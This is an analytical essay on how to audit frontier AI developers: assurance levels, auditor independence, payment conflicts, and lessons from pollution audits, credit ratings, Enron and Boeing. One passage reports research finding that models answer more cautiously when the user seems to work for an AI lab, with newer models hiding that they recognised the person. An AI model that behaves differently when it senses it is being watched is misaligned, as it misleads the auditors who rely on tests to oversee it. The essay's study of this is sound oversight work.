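Suppose auditors want to know whether someone at the developer acts within an hour when the assistant helps a user plan an attack. Through the public interface, they can ask for help planning an attack and wait. If nothing happens to their account, they cannot tell whether the classifier missed the request or staff ignored the alert. The developer promises in its documents to respond within an hour. The auditors find the fault only in the logs, where the typical response time is 40 minutes on weekdays and nine hours at weekends. They learn the cause from staff, who explain in interviews that a manager cut the weekend shift in March.

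Developers often keep an internal version of a model that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and access to it lets auditors test what the model can do. If the public assistant refuses to help design a weapon, auditors can't tell from the refusal whether it could have helped. If the internal version gives useful help, safety depends on the refusals and filters, and a successful jailbreak would be much more serious than if the internal version couldn't help.

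Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to staff, and that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. This is a good reason to distrust a developer that offers many files but few interviews.

Working from inside the company can also distort the tests. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect. An auditor who tests a model only from the developer's offices may therefore see more cautious answers than ordinary users get.

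Samples of real conversations avoid this problem. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that having people read random conversations is enough, because it does not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors need real conversations to measure how the assistant behaves now, and they need prepared tests to look for dangers that have not yet appeared.

The FRONTIER Act would give both kinds of auditor access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, but on different terms. A developer's security rules for an IVO would have to be narrowly tailored, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. For the yearly compliance audit, the developer could restrict note-taking and copying, and those limits would not have to be narrow. A ban on notes would still let an auditor read a policy, but would make it very hard to recount 2,000 conversations.

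### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit supports. The table describes each level and what a clean report at that level would mean for the example assistant.

| Level | What it requires | What a clean report would support |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A limited examination of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The assistant behaved as described in the tests, if the developer's information was honest |
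| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a review of risks across the whole company | The developer's safeguards and management work broadly as it says, though it could still have hidden something |
| AAL-3 | Continuous monitoring and few assumptions taken on trust | The same, with more confidence, and for as long as the monitoring continues |
| AAL-4 | Checks strong enough to defeat a developer that tries to deceive the auditors | The developer is not hiding anything serious |

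The paper treats AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026 and recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. It sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The two highest levels still need research.

The largest practical change comes between AAL-1 and AAL-2, because the auditors start to examine the company as well as the product. Auditors who tested only the public assistant could find that it refuses dangerous requests and miss an unrestricted copy that the developer's engineers use every day. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this mistake of judging the whole from a part an abstraction error.

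Rough arithmetic shows why the level matters. Suppose one developer in ten is hiding a serious fault, and auditors never accuse an honest one. If an audit would expose 20 percent of hidden faults, a clean report lowers the chance that a developer is hiding one from 10 percent to about 8. The chance falls to about 4 percent if the audit would expose 60 percent of hidden faults, and to about half of 1 percent if it would expose 95 percent. A clean report from a weak audit should hardly change anyone's mind, but a press release can make it look the same as one from a strong audit.

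A regulator should therefore write the level into the licence and make auditors print it on the first page of the report. AAL-2 would be a sensible requirement for the example assistant. The levels are not yet an official standard, and several organizations whose staff contributed to the paper, such as METR and Apollo Research, evaluate AI models and could gain work if regulators adopted the scheme. That is a reason for the regulator to define the levels itself, although the paper's description of AAL-4 as "not yet feasible" suggests that it was not written to promote their services.

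### The candidates

| Auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government examiners | Legal powers, and access to secret intelligence about threats | Politicians can redirect them, silence them or cut their budget |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Research skill and a mission to find dangers | They are small and often depend on developers' goodwill for access |
| Accredited private firms | They can grow quickly and know how to check controls | They want to keep their clients |
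| Individual experts appointed by a regulator | The regulator can choose the right person for each question | They often have other jobs and no staff |
| Inspectors stationed inside companies | They see how people work every day | They may become friends with the people they inspect |

Private firms can adapt methods they already sell. Desai describes a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls, with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Such work suits checking the example assistant's access controls and alert records, but is less suited to judging whether a new model could help design a pathogen, which requires specialists and sometimes classified knowledge.

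Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's answers are not enough. It can appoint experts to do the work, including members of the Act's scientific panel. They must have up-to-date expertise and be independent of every AI provider. The Commission can request access to the model through its programming interface, its source code or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the example assistant's developer, 3 percent would be $60 million.

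Because the Commission appoints the expert, the developer cannot choose a lenient one. But a professor who has only a few weeks free can't monitor a system for a year, so appointed experts are best at settling a defined dispute, such as whether a new version is more dangerous than the last.

### Government examiners and political pressure

Government examiners do not depend on developers for business, but they do answer to politicians. The American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, cites two former officials who said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit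 the industry.

A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they describe a change in the same direction.

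Kratsios also attended the meeting where the government and six AI companies set deadlines for their voluntary accord. If one official both negotiates with developers and supervises the people who test their models, outsiders have no way to tell whether a mild test result reflects the evidence or the negotiations.

The centre was already weak. It hired and fired one director within days in April, lost the next after a few months, and now has no permanent leader. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. Its budget is $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's and less than the example assistant earns in two days. Each AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so the whole budget would pay for ten at most.

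Being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money, as some people argue, and a testing body needs influence to be useful. But extra money would not make the centre's findings more believable if nobody outside the government could read them. A duty to publish results on a fixed schedule, with only dangerous details removed, would be a better safeguard than the centre's place in the organization chart. A licensing regulator should also have private or nonprofit auditors repeat some of the government's tests, so that a changed finding would be easier to notice.

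### Inspectors stationed inside companies

The best-known model is the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which stations two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. NRC rules require the operator to provide office space on site and to give inspectors who meet the security and safety requirements the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived, so even resident inspectors can make surprise visits. The NRC has long limited inspectors' stays at one plant, normally to seven years, to protect their objectivity.

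An AI company has less physical equipment to inspect than an industrial plant, so a resident auditor would need accounts on the developer's internal systems that show the alert queue and the training runs. The auditor would also need to attend the meetings that decide whether to release a model, because the logs may never record that a manager overruled the safety team.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar in September 2026. According to Krywko, outside evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* included evaluators inside labs in an outline for legislation.

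Critics worry that auditors who share an office with the people they judge will grow too close to them. Chiodo describes auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticize their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Both also object to the company's control over redactions, and Edwards expects those decisions to be political and commercial.

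The second objection is easier to answer. Some redactions are necessary, since a report that explained an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers. But the developer does not have to decide alone what to redact. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could read the full report and would rule on disputed redactions within 30 days.

Friendships between residents and the staff they monitor are harder to regulate. A seven-year term is far too long in an industry that replaces its models several times a year, so the example assistant's residents might stay for 18 months, with overlapping terms. They should work for the regulator and have no say over the yearly audit. A separate team would carry out that audit and could notice anything the residents had come to accept as normal.

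*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, describes a California bill, introduced on 7 December, that would have the state assign evaluators to work inside large developers. A developer therefore could not pick evaluators it expected to be friendly. The bill would also strengthen whistleblower protections and let the state's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders.

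Its sponsor's best argument is that much of what the public knows about recent incidents of lost control comes from companies' voluntary reports. It is unclear whether any of them met the reporting threshold in SB 53. A stationed evaluator could see an incident even if the developer decided it did not count.

The bill's strongest duties apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Under the California bill, a firm that spent $400 million a year would have evaluators on site, while the FRONTIER Act would not require it to hire an IVO. Federal law could still stop the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft Great American AI Act, which would override state laws, could conflict with some of California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development.

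### How SB 813, AB 1405 and the FRONTIER Act choose auditors

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an auditor gets | A voluntary certification | A place on a state register | A federal licence |
| Who sets the standard | The Government Operations Agency, with working groups | The state, through rules on independence, transparency and integrity | The Under Secretary, who also approves each IVO's own plan |
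| Can an auditor work without it? | Yes | No | No for assessments, yes for compliance audits |
| Who picks the auditor for a developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |

The two Californian laws complement each other. Under SB 813, working groups of interested parties will help write the standards for IVOs. AB 1405 bars any unregistered person or company from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified on both bills. Registration makes auditors easier to find and hold to account, but it is weak evidence of skill. If officials read "AI audit" broadly, the ban could hinder academics who test models without a contract.

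StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's new system is meant to evaluate whether models comply with state law. That is a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe, since the state's law on frontier models mostly requires disclosure. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

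The FRONTIER Act would put far more pressure on the auditor. Panels of experts could advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. IVOs would have to disclose their funding and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to carry unacceptable risk, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make.

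This gives an IVO a strong reason to look for faults, but it may also encourage the IVO to list 200 possible weaknesses so that nobody can later say it missed one. The Under Secretary could reduce this risk by requiring IVOs to rank their findings and identify the few that the developer must fix first.

The bill's fines for breaking the assessment rules apply only to developers. An IVO that knowingly misrepresented its findings would mainly risk losing its licence, which is a serious threat only if the Under Secretary is willing to revoke it. If there are only two or three licensed IVOs, revoking one licence could leave several developers without an assessor. Banks and listed companies have had the same problem with the few large accounting firms.

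### The White House accord

Some developers will have outside auditors before any of these laws requires it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, they are to announce a timetable for technical controls and form internal teams to monitor model safety. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then.

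The promises are voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that they were described as "morally binding", which in practice means that no court will enforce them. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and by early November the administration had not said how it would check what the companies do. Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will presumably check.

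Desai's main criticism is that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by hiring a firm for a two-week review of documents chosen by the company's own lawyers, or by allowing a six-month examination at AAL-2. Schellman would probably win business if the government required accredited auditors, so Desai has an interest in that remedy. But the gap is real, and companies could narrow it by publishing each auditor's name, scope, access and other business with the developer.

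### Scarce people who change sides

A shortage of qualified auditors could delay mandatory assessments. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would not have to undergo assessments until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO with the capacity to do the work. If no suitable IVO applied, the requirement would never take effect. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

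The obvious people to recruit as auditors are those who have built or tested frontier models at a developer. The notes on contributors to *Trust but Verify*, the November report on California's law, show how small this field is. One member of the writing group now works at the state office that receives developers' incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests any of them did anything wrong, but an auditor who expects to apply for a job at a developer soon may hesitate to embarrass it.

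*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. The design of these periods greatly affects the supply of auditors. Suppose 200 people are qualified, and 100 of them have worked for one of six developers in the past two years, split evenly among the six. Barring those 100 from auditing any developer would halve the supply. If they were barred only from auditing their former employer, each audit would lose about 17 people and have about 183 available.

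The narrower rule is better for now, although it has a drawback. A former employee of one company might go easy on an old rival's common faults, or might learn secrets valuable to old colleagues. The regulator can keep such people away from plans and training methods while letting them test the released model. Auditors should also wait at least a year before taking a job with a developer they have audited, and the regulator may have to pay them more to compensate.

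### Keeping secrets while letting auditors in

A developer has good reason to worry about leaks, because auditors might see how it trains its models, which jailbreaks still work and what users have said in private. If 200 employees can already reach some of this material, five auditors add only 2.5 percent to the number of people who might leak it. But an auditor who inspects all six companies in the accord is a more attractive target for spies than an employee of one, because breaking into that auditor's computer might reveal something about each company.

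Most of this risk comes from copies that leave the developer's premises. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site, under strict confidentiality agreements, and using AI to summarize or analyze material the developer cannot share directly. The auditors should control that software and compare some of its summaries with the originals. Otherwise, the developer could decide what the summaries leave out.

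For the example assistant, the licence could divide access like this:

| Material | Who may see it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nobody directly; auditors run their tests through approved software | The developer's servers |
| Raw conversations | Three named auditors | Read-only computers in the developer's offices |
| Jailbreaks that still work | Technical auditors and the regulator's security staff | Secure rooms at the developer or the regulator |
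| Training methods and release plans | The lead auditor and one specialist without recent ties to a competitor | The developer's offices, where their notes also stay |
| Safety policies, shift records and alert times | The whole team | Auditors may keep copies |

Developers will sometimes claim that a document is too sensitive to share even under these rules. The regulator should examine the document and settle the dispute within two days, while the auditors continue with the rest of their work. If the auditors never see the document, they should name the missing evidence in their report and say which conclusions they could not reach without it.

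## What happens when the developer pays its auditor

An auditor with the right skills and full access may still soften its report to keep a client. The strength of this temptation depends more on what else the developer controls than on whose money pays for the audit.

### Four powers that often go together

People who object that a developer "pays" its auditor may have any of four powers in mind, and a law can give each power to a different party.

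| Power | How a developer could use it to get a lenient audit |
|---|---|
| Bearing the cost | Hardly at all, if it can neither refuse the bill nor reduce it |
| Choosing the auditor | Pick the firm least likely to find a fault |
| Setting the fee | Offer too little for thorough work, or so much that the auditor fears losing the contract |
| Renewing the contract | Replace an auditor that reports a fault |

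A company that hires its own auditor can usually choose the auditor, negotiate the fee and switch to someone else the next year. A restaurant that pays the city a fixed fee for its inspection has none of these powers, even though it also pays to be inspected.

Letting a developer choose its auditor can weaken audits even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five firms are qualified to audit the example assistant, and their chances of finding a particular hidden fault are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent. If the regulator picked a firm at random, the chance of finding the fault would be 60 percent. A developer that knows about the fault and knows which firm is least likely to find it can hire that firm and cut the chance to 20 percent.

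A low fee has a similar effect, because a firm that charges for two weeks of work will spend about two weeks on the audit. The developer's power to renew the contract is more dangerous, because it gives the auditor a reason to hide a fault it has already found.

### What a harsh report costs the auditor

Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $1 million a year from the example assistant's developer. After a clean report, the developer renews the contract with probability 0.9. After a harsh one, the chance of the next renewal falls to 0.5, and if the auditor keeps the contract, later chances return to 0.9. Let π be the yearly profit, *r* the usual chance of renewal and *h* the chance after a harsh report. A renewed contract is then worth π/(1 − *r*) on average, or $10 million, and a harsh report costs the auditor:

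(*r* − *h*) × π/(1 − *r*) = (0.9 − 0.5) × $10 million = $4 million

The auditor therefore gives up four years of profit by reporting honestly once. This estimate counts a dollar in ten years the same as a dollar today. If the auditor discounts future profits by 10 percent a year, the cost falls to about $2 million. If it also earns $2 million a year from consulting for the same developer, and would lose that work too, the undiscounted cost rises to $12 million.

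An auditor profits on average from a false clean report unless the chance of exposure, multiplied by what the auditor would then lose, is more than $4 million. The table is based on the assumption that a back-check, in which a second team independently repeats part of the audit, always exposes a false report.

| Chance of a back-check | Loss needed to deter a false report | Would losing its licence deter the auditor? |
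|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $80 million | No, even if it has six such clients |
| 20 percent | $20 million | Only if it has at least three |
| 40 percent | $10 million | Only if it has at least two |

The last column values each client at $9 million in expected future profit, because renewal is not certain. An auditor with all six companies in the White House accord as clients would have $54 million to lose. In such a small market, the threat of losing a licence can't make up for rare back-checks. If auditing is less profitable than assumed, the dollar figures shrink in proportion, but the auditor still needs the same number of clients.

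Back-checkers will also miss some false reports. If they expose four in five of the false reports they check, back-checking 20 percent of reports gives a 16 percent chance of exposure, and the loss needed rises to $25 million.

The calculation leaves out professional pride and conscience, which keep many auditors honest when lying would be profitable. It also leaves out easier ways to please a client than reporting a false number, such as calling a serious weakness "moderate" or accepting a thin explanation from the developer's staff. A back-check is much less likely to expose these than a false number.

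### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from an experiment that ran alongside the inspection trial in Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether hiring and paying auditors differently would make their reports more honest.

Since 1996, the state had required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution and sent the readings to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports. But plants shopped around, and paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some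 auditors were probably making up readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. About half, the control group, went on hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the treatment group, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study.
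- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, without notice and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at some control plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports under each system with independent measurements.

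| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19 percent | 14 percent |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29 percent | about 5 percent |

In the control group, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the back-check readings exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, though auditors of plants in the treatment group still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

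Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 that took part in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at treatment plants than at control plants. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones, which matters for a regulator that relies on vetting auditors' character.

The treatment plants also polluted less on average, by 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

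Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator was much harsher on extreme violations. When it acted on readings above ten times the limit, it ordered or threatened closure, or had the plant's power cut off, over 70 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for readings up to 1.5 times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. Similarly, an honest report that the example assistant is at 22 failures per million will change little if the developer expects no response below 40.

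The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every treatment plant received all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. The changes probably also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a central pool would not stop them from seeking out lenient ones. If the fee were too low, even a randomly assigned auditor would skip measurements. Without back-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

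Two results hint that bonuses and back-checks each had an effect of their own. When accuracy bonuses began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at treatment plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. At control plants, auditors who had recently had a back-check reported more accurately. However, the researchers did not randomly assign when the bonuses began, and they call the back-check result tentative. A government that copied only the central pool could not count on an 80 percent drop in false reports.

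The reform seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, though they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also warn that the results might fade over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

Parts of an AI audit would be harder to back-check than a chimney's emissions. A second team can recount the same 2,000 flagged conversations and compare the totals, but it can't so easily check the first team's opinion that the developer's managers take safety seriously, because competent auditors may disagree about that. The Gujarat results therefore apply best to the parts of an audit that produce numbers or facts someone can look up, such as how long staff took to answer an alert.

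### Higher ratings after bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors once paid for these ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead. Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's to rate the same bonds.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's was already charging issuers, while S&P at first still charged investors and gave lower ratings than Moody's did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Because Moody's had rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the bond market can't explain the rise.

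Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This pattern is consistent with S&P pleasing its most valuable clients.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same change more favourably. An issuer that pays an agency has a contract with it and may share more private information. The paper found that after the switch, issuer-paid ratings became better and earlier predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones. More optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies also predicted higher profits, so some of the higher ratings may have been deserved. Both accounts could be partly true, since an agency can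 learn more about all its clients and still favour a few of them.

Recent comparisons suggest that the payer alone doesn't determine the quality of a credit rating. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Of the issuer-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

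Changing the payer can also replace one bias with another. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalized the credit rating agency Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it did not know which investments its clients held. In an experiment in *Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2020), investor-paid raters tended to favour their clients' positions, though less so when they expected sophisticated investors to scrutinize the rating. An AI auditor hired by a developer's business customers could have a similar problem, because a customer that has built its products on the assistant may not want the auditor to recommend that the regulator suspend it.

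Adding a second auditor may help more than changing who pays the first. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative and more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones began to rate the same company, even though issuers were still paying S&P. Egan-Jones' rating worked much like a back-check because anyone could compare it with S&P's.

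### Factories, Enron and Boeing

Companies that sell clothes, toys and electronics often require audits of working conditions in the factories that supply them. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when the buyer did. Buyers may choose to pay for audits where they suspect violations, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. But factory auditors, like AI auditors, spend much of their time interviewing staff and reading records, which leaves more room for leniency than measuring pollution does.

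An auditor can behave recklessly even when it has a great deal to lose, as Arthur Andersen did with the energy company Enron. Andersen was then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 staff. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron because of its risky accounting. They noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it as a client. Weeks later, after Enron complained about a partner who had objected to some of its accounting, Andersen took him off the work. Enron went bankrupt in December, and within a year Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

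Enron brought in less than 1 percent of Andersen's revenue, so by the calculation above, the firm should have risked losing the client. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston partners who handled its account than to the rest of the firm. Those partners gained from keeping it, while colleagues around the world shared the loss when the firm collapsed. A regulator that relies on an auditor's concern for its reputation should ask how the auditor pays the people who sign its reports.

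Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which companies still pay their auditors. The law required independent directors, not managers, to choose the auditor, restricted the other services that an auditor may sell to its client, and created a body to inspect auditors' work. As Duflo and colleagues recount, three former SEC chairmen also supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the law did not require it.

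Companies have even more influence over aircraft certification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. Boeing chose these employees, set their salaries and decided their promotions. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House of Representatives committee investigated and cited a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the employees who responded, 39 percent said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Delegation was one of several problems, along with design errors and information that Boeing had kept from the FAA.

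A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the individuals a manufacturer selects for this role. Congress kept delegation partly because the FAA would struggle to hire enough specialists to do the work itself. An AI regulator will face the same shortage and will have to use much of what developers' own safety teams find. It should treat those findings as evidence from the developer, not as an audit.

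### The case for letting developers pay

In fairness, a company that creates a risk and profits from it should pay for the checks. If taxpayers paid $2.5 million a year to review the example assistant, they would be subsidizing a company with $2 billion in revenue. Politicians could also cut the money whenever other needs seemed more urgent. These reasons justify charging the developer, but they don't justify letting it choose the auditor, set the fee or decide whether to renew the contract.

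Defenders of the usual arrangement can point to auditors' reputations. An auditor known for approving anything has little to sell, because nobody believes its reports. Penn State's *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters* describes a study of 537 companies from 2003 to 2015 that found issuer-paid agencies rated riskier companies more accurately and promptly. Companies that later went bankrupt were much less likely to have received a misleading rating. The researchers think that agencies took more care with these companies because a mistake would be easy to notice.

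Even Gujarat's market had some honest auditors. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms at control plants. Fifteen of them reported less pollution, on average, than the back-checks found, but some were close to the truth. An auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 12 percent more per audit than one at the 25th, and its clients faced 22 percent fewer costly penalties. The most likely explanation is that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. The evidence is tentative because it covers only 17 firms, and chance could explain the difference in pay.

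A careful AI developer may well hire an auditor with a reputation for strictness to prove that it is careful, but the regulator most needs accurate reports on careless developers, and those will look for another auditor. Reputation also depends on mistakes coming to light. A bankruptcy is public, and anyone can look up the company's last credit rating. But if the example assistant has a fault that the classifier doesn't detect, a false clean report on it could go unnoticed for years.

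The rating market is also unusually concentrated, with three agencies doing at least 95 percent of the work. An issuer that dislikes its rating has few other agencies to turn to, so each agency risks less business by being strict. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentration improves auditors' incentives but argue that recent American history shows it is not enough without a regulator.

Legal liability could make a false report much more expensive. If victims of a disaster could sue a careless auditor, a single case might cost it more than the $80 million needed to deter a false report at a 5 percent chance of exposure. The case might also bring out emails that no back-checker would see. But a small auditor would go bankrupt long before paying that much, and a lawsuit begins only after people have been hurt.

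Long relationships also have benefits. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent financial reporting was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a company, with no evidence that it became more likely in long relationships. A new auditor doesn't yet know where to look, and the example assistant's auditors might need months to learn how its logs, tools and alerts fit together. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assign auditors for more than one year where they need time to learn about a client.

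The factory study suggests the opposite, because individual auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. These findings are compatible if an audit firm's knowledge of a client improves audits while personal friendships weaken them. Sarbanes-Oxley lets a company keep its audit firm but requires the firm to change the lead partner every five years. A regulator could do something similar for AI by assigning a firm for four or five years and replacing its team leader halfway through. The developer would get experienced auditors but could not dismiss them.

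Desai would let auditors do business with developers but says they should disclose commercial relationships before they start, document how they handle conflicts of interest and submit their work to independent quality review. Disclosure lets readers know about an auditor's financial interest but doesn't remove it. Independent review is more promising, especially if the reviewers repeat some of the tests rather than just reading the audit file.

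### The FRONTIER Act's ban on result-dependent fees

The FRONTIER Act bans making payment for the yearly compliance audit depend on the result. This rules out the crudest arrangement, such as a $500,000 bonus for a clean report, and should also stop a developer from withholding the fee after a harsh one. There is a precedent in the 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies, which required upfront payment for ratings.

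But the ban would not change the incentive calculated above, where the auditor receives the same fee for a clean report as for a harsh one and the whole $4 million comes from the lower chance of renewal after a harsh report. The bill still lets the developer decide whether to renew. Its rule against financial interests probably does not cover the hope of another contract, because if it did, a developer could hardly ever hire the same auditor twice.

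| | Ordinary Gujarat audits | Gujarat experiment | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | The plant | A pool raised for the study | The developer |
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | The developer |
| Who sets the fee | The plant and the auditor | The researchers | The developer and the auditor |
| Who decides whether the auditor returns | The plant | The researchers | The developer |
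| Back-checks | None as a rule | 20 percent of readings | Possible for very large developers, but not required |

In the first four rows of the table, the bill resembles the system that produced false reports in Gujarat. American auditors of frontier AI may be more scrupulous, and the companies they audit are far more visible than a textile plant, but a law should not depend on either.

The ban also covers only the compliance audit. The US House of Representatives bill contains no such rule for IVOs' assessments, although these require more judgement and so leave more room for leniency. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and could extend the ban to them. Putting that extension in the statute would be safer, because a later Under Secretary could weaken a regulation.

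The bill's shield against lawsuits also weakens deterrence. No court could find an IVO guilty of wilful misconduct if it had followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's guidance. The main remaining deterrent is the threat of losing its licence. With the figures above, that threat would deter an IVO with six clients if the chance of exposure were at least 7.4 percent, but for an IVO with one client the chance would have to be at least about 44 percent.

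The Under Secretary could raise the chance of exposure by ordering extra assessments to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", which would amount to back-checks. Six very large developers would produce at least 12 assessment reports a year, so repeating a fifth of them would take two or three extra assessments. But the bill doesn't require any, and doesn't say who would pay. If the Under Secretary told the developer to obtain the extra assessment, the developer could choose the back-checker too. The Under Secretary would do better to use another power in the same clause and order a licensed IVO to do the work directly.

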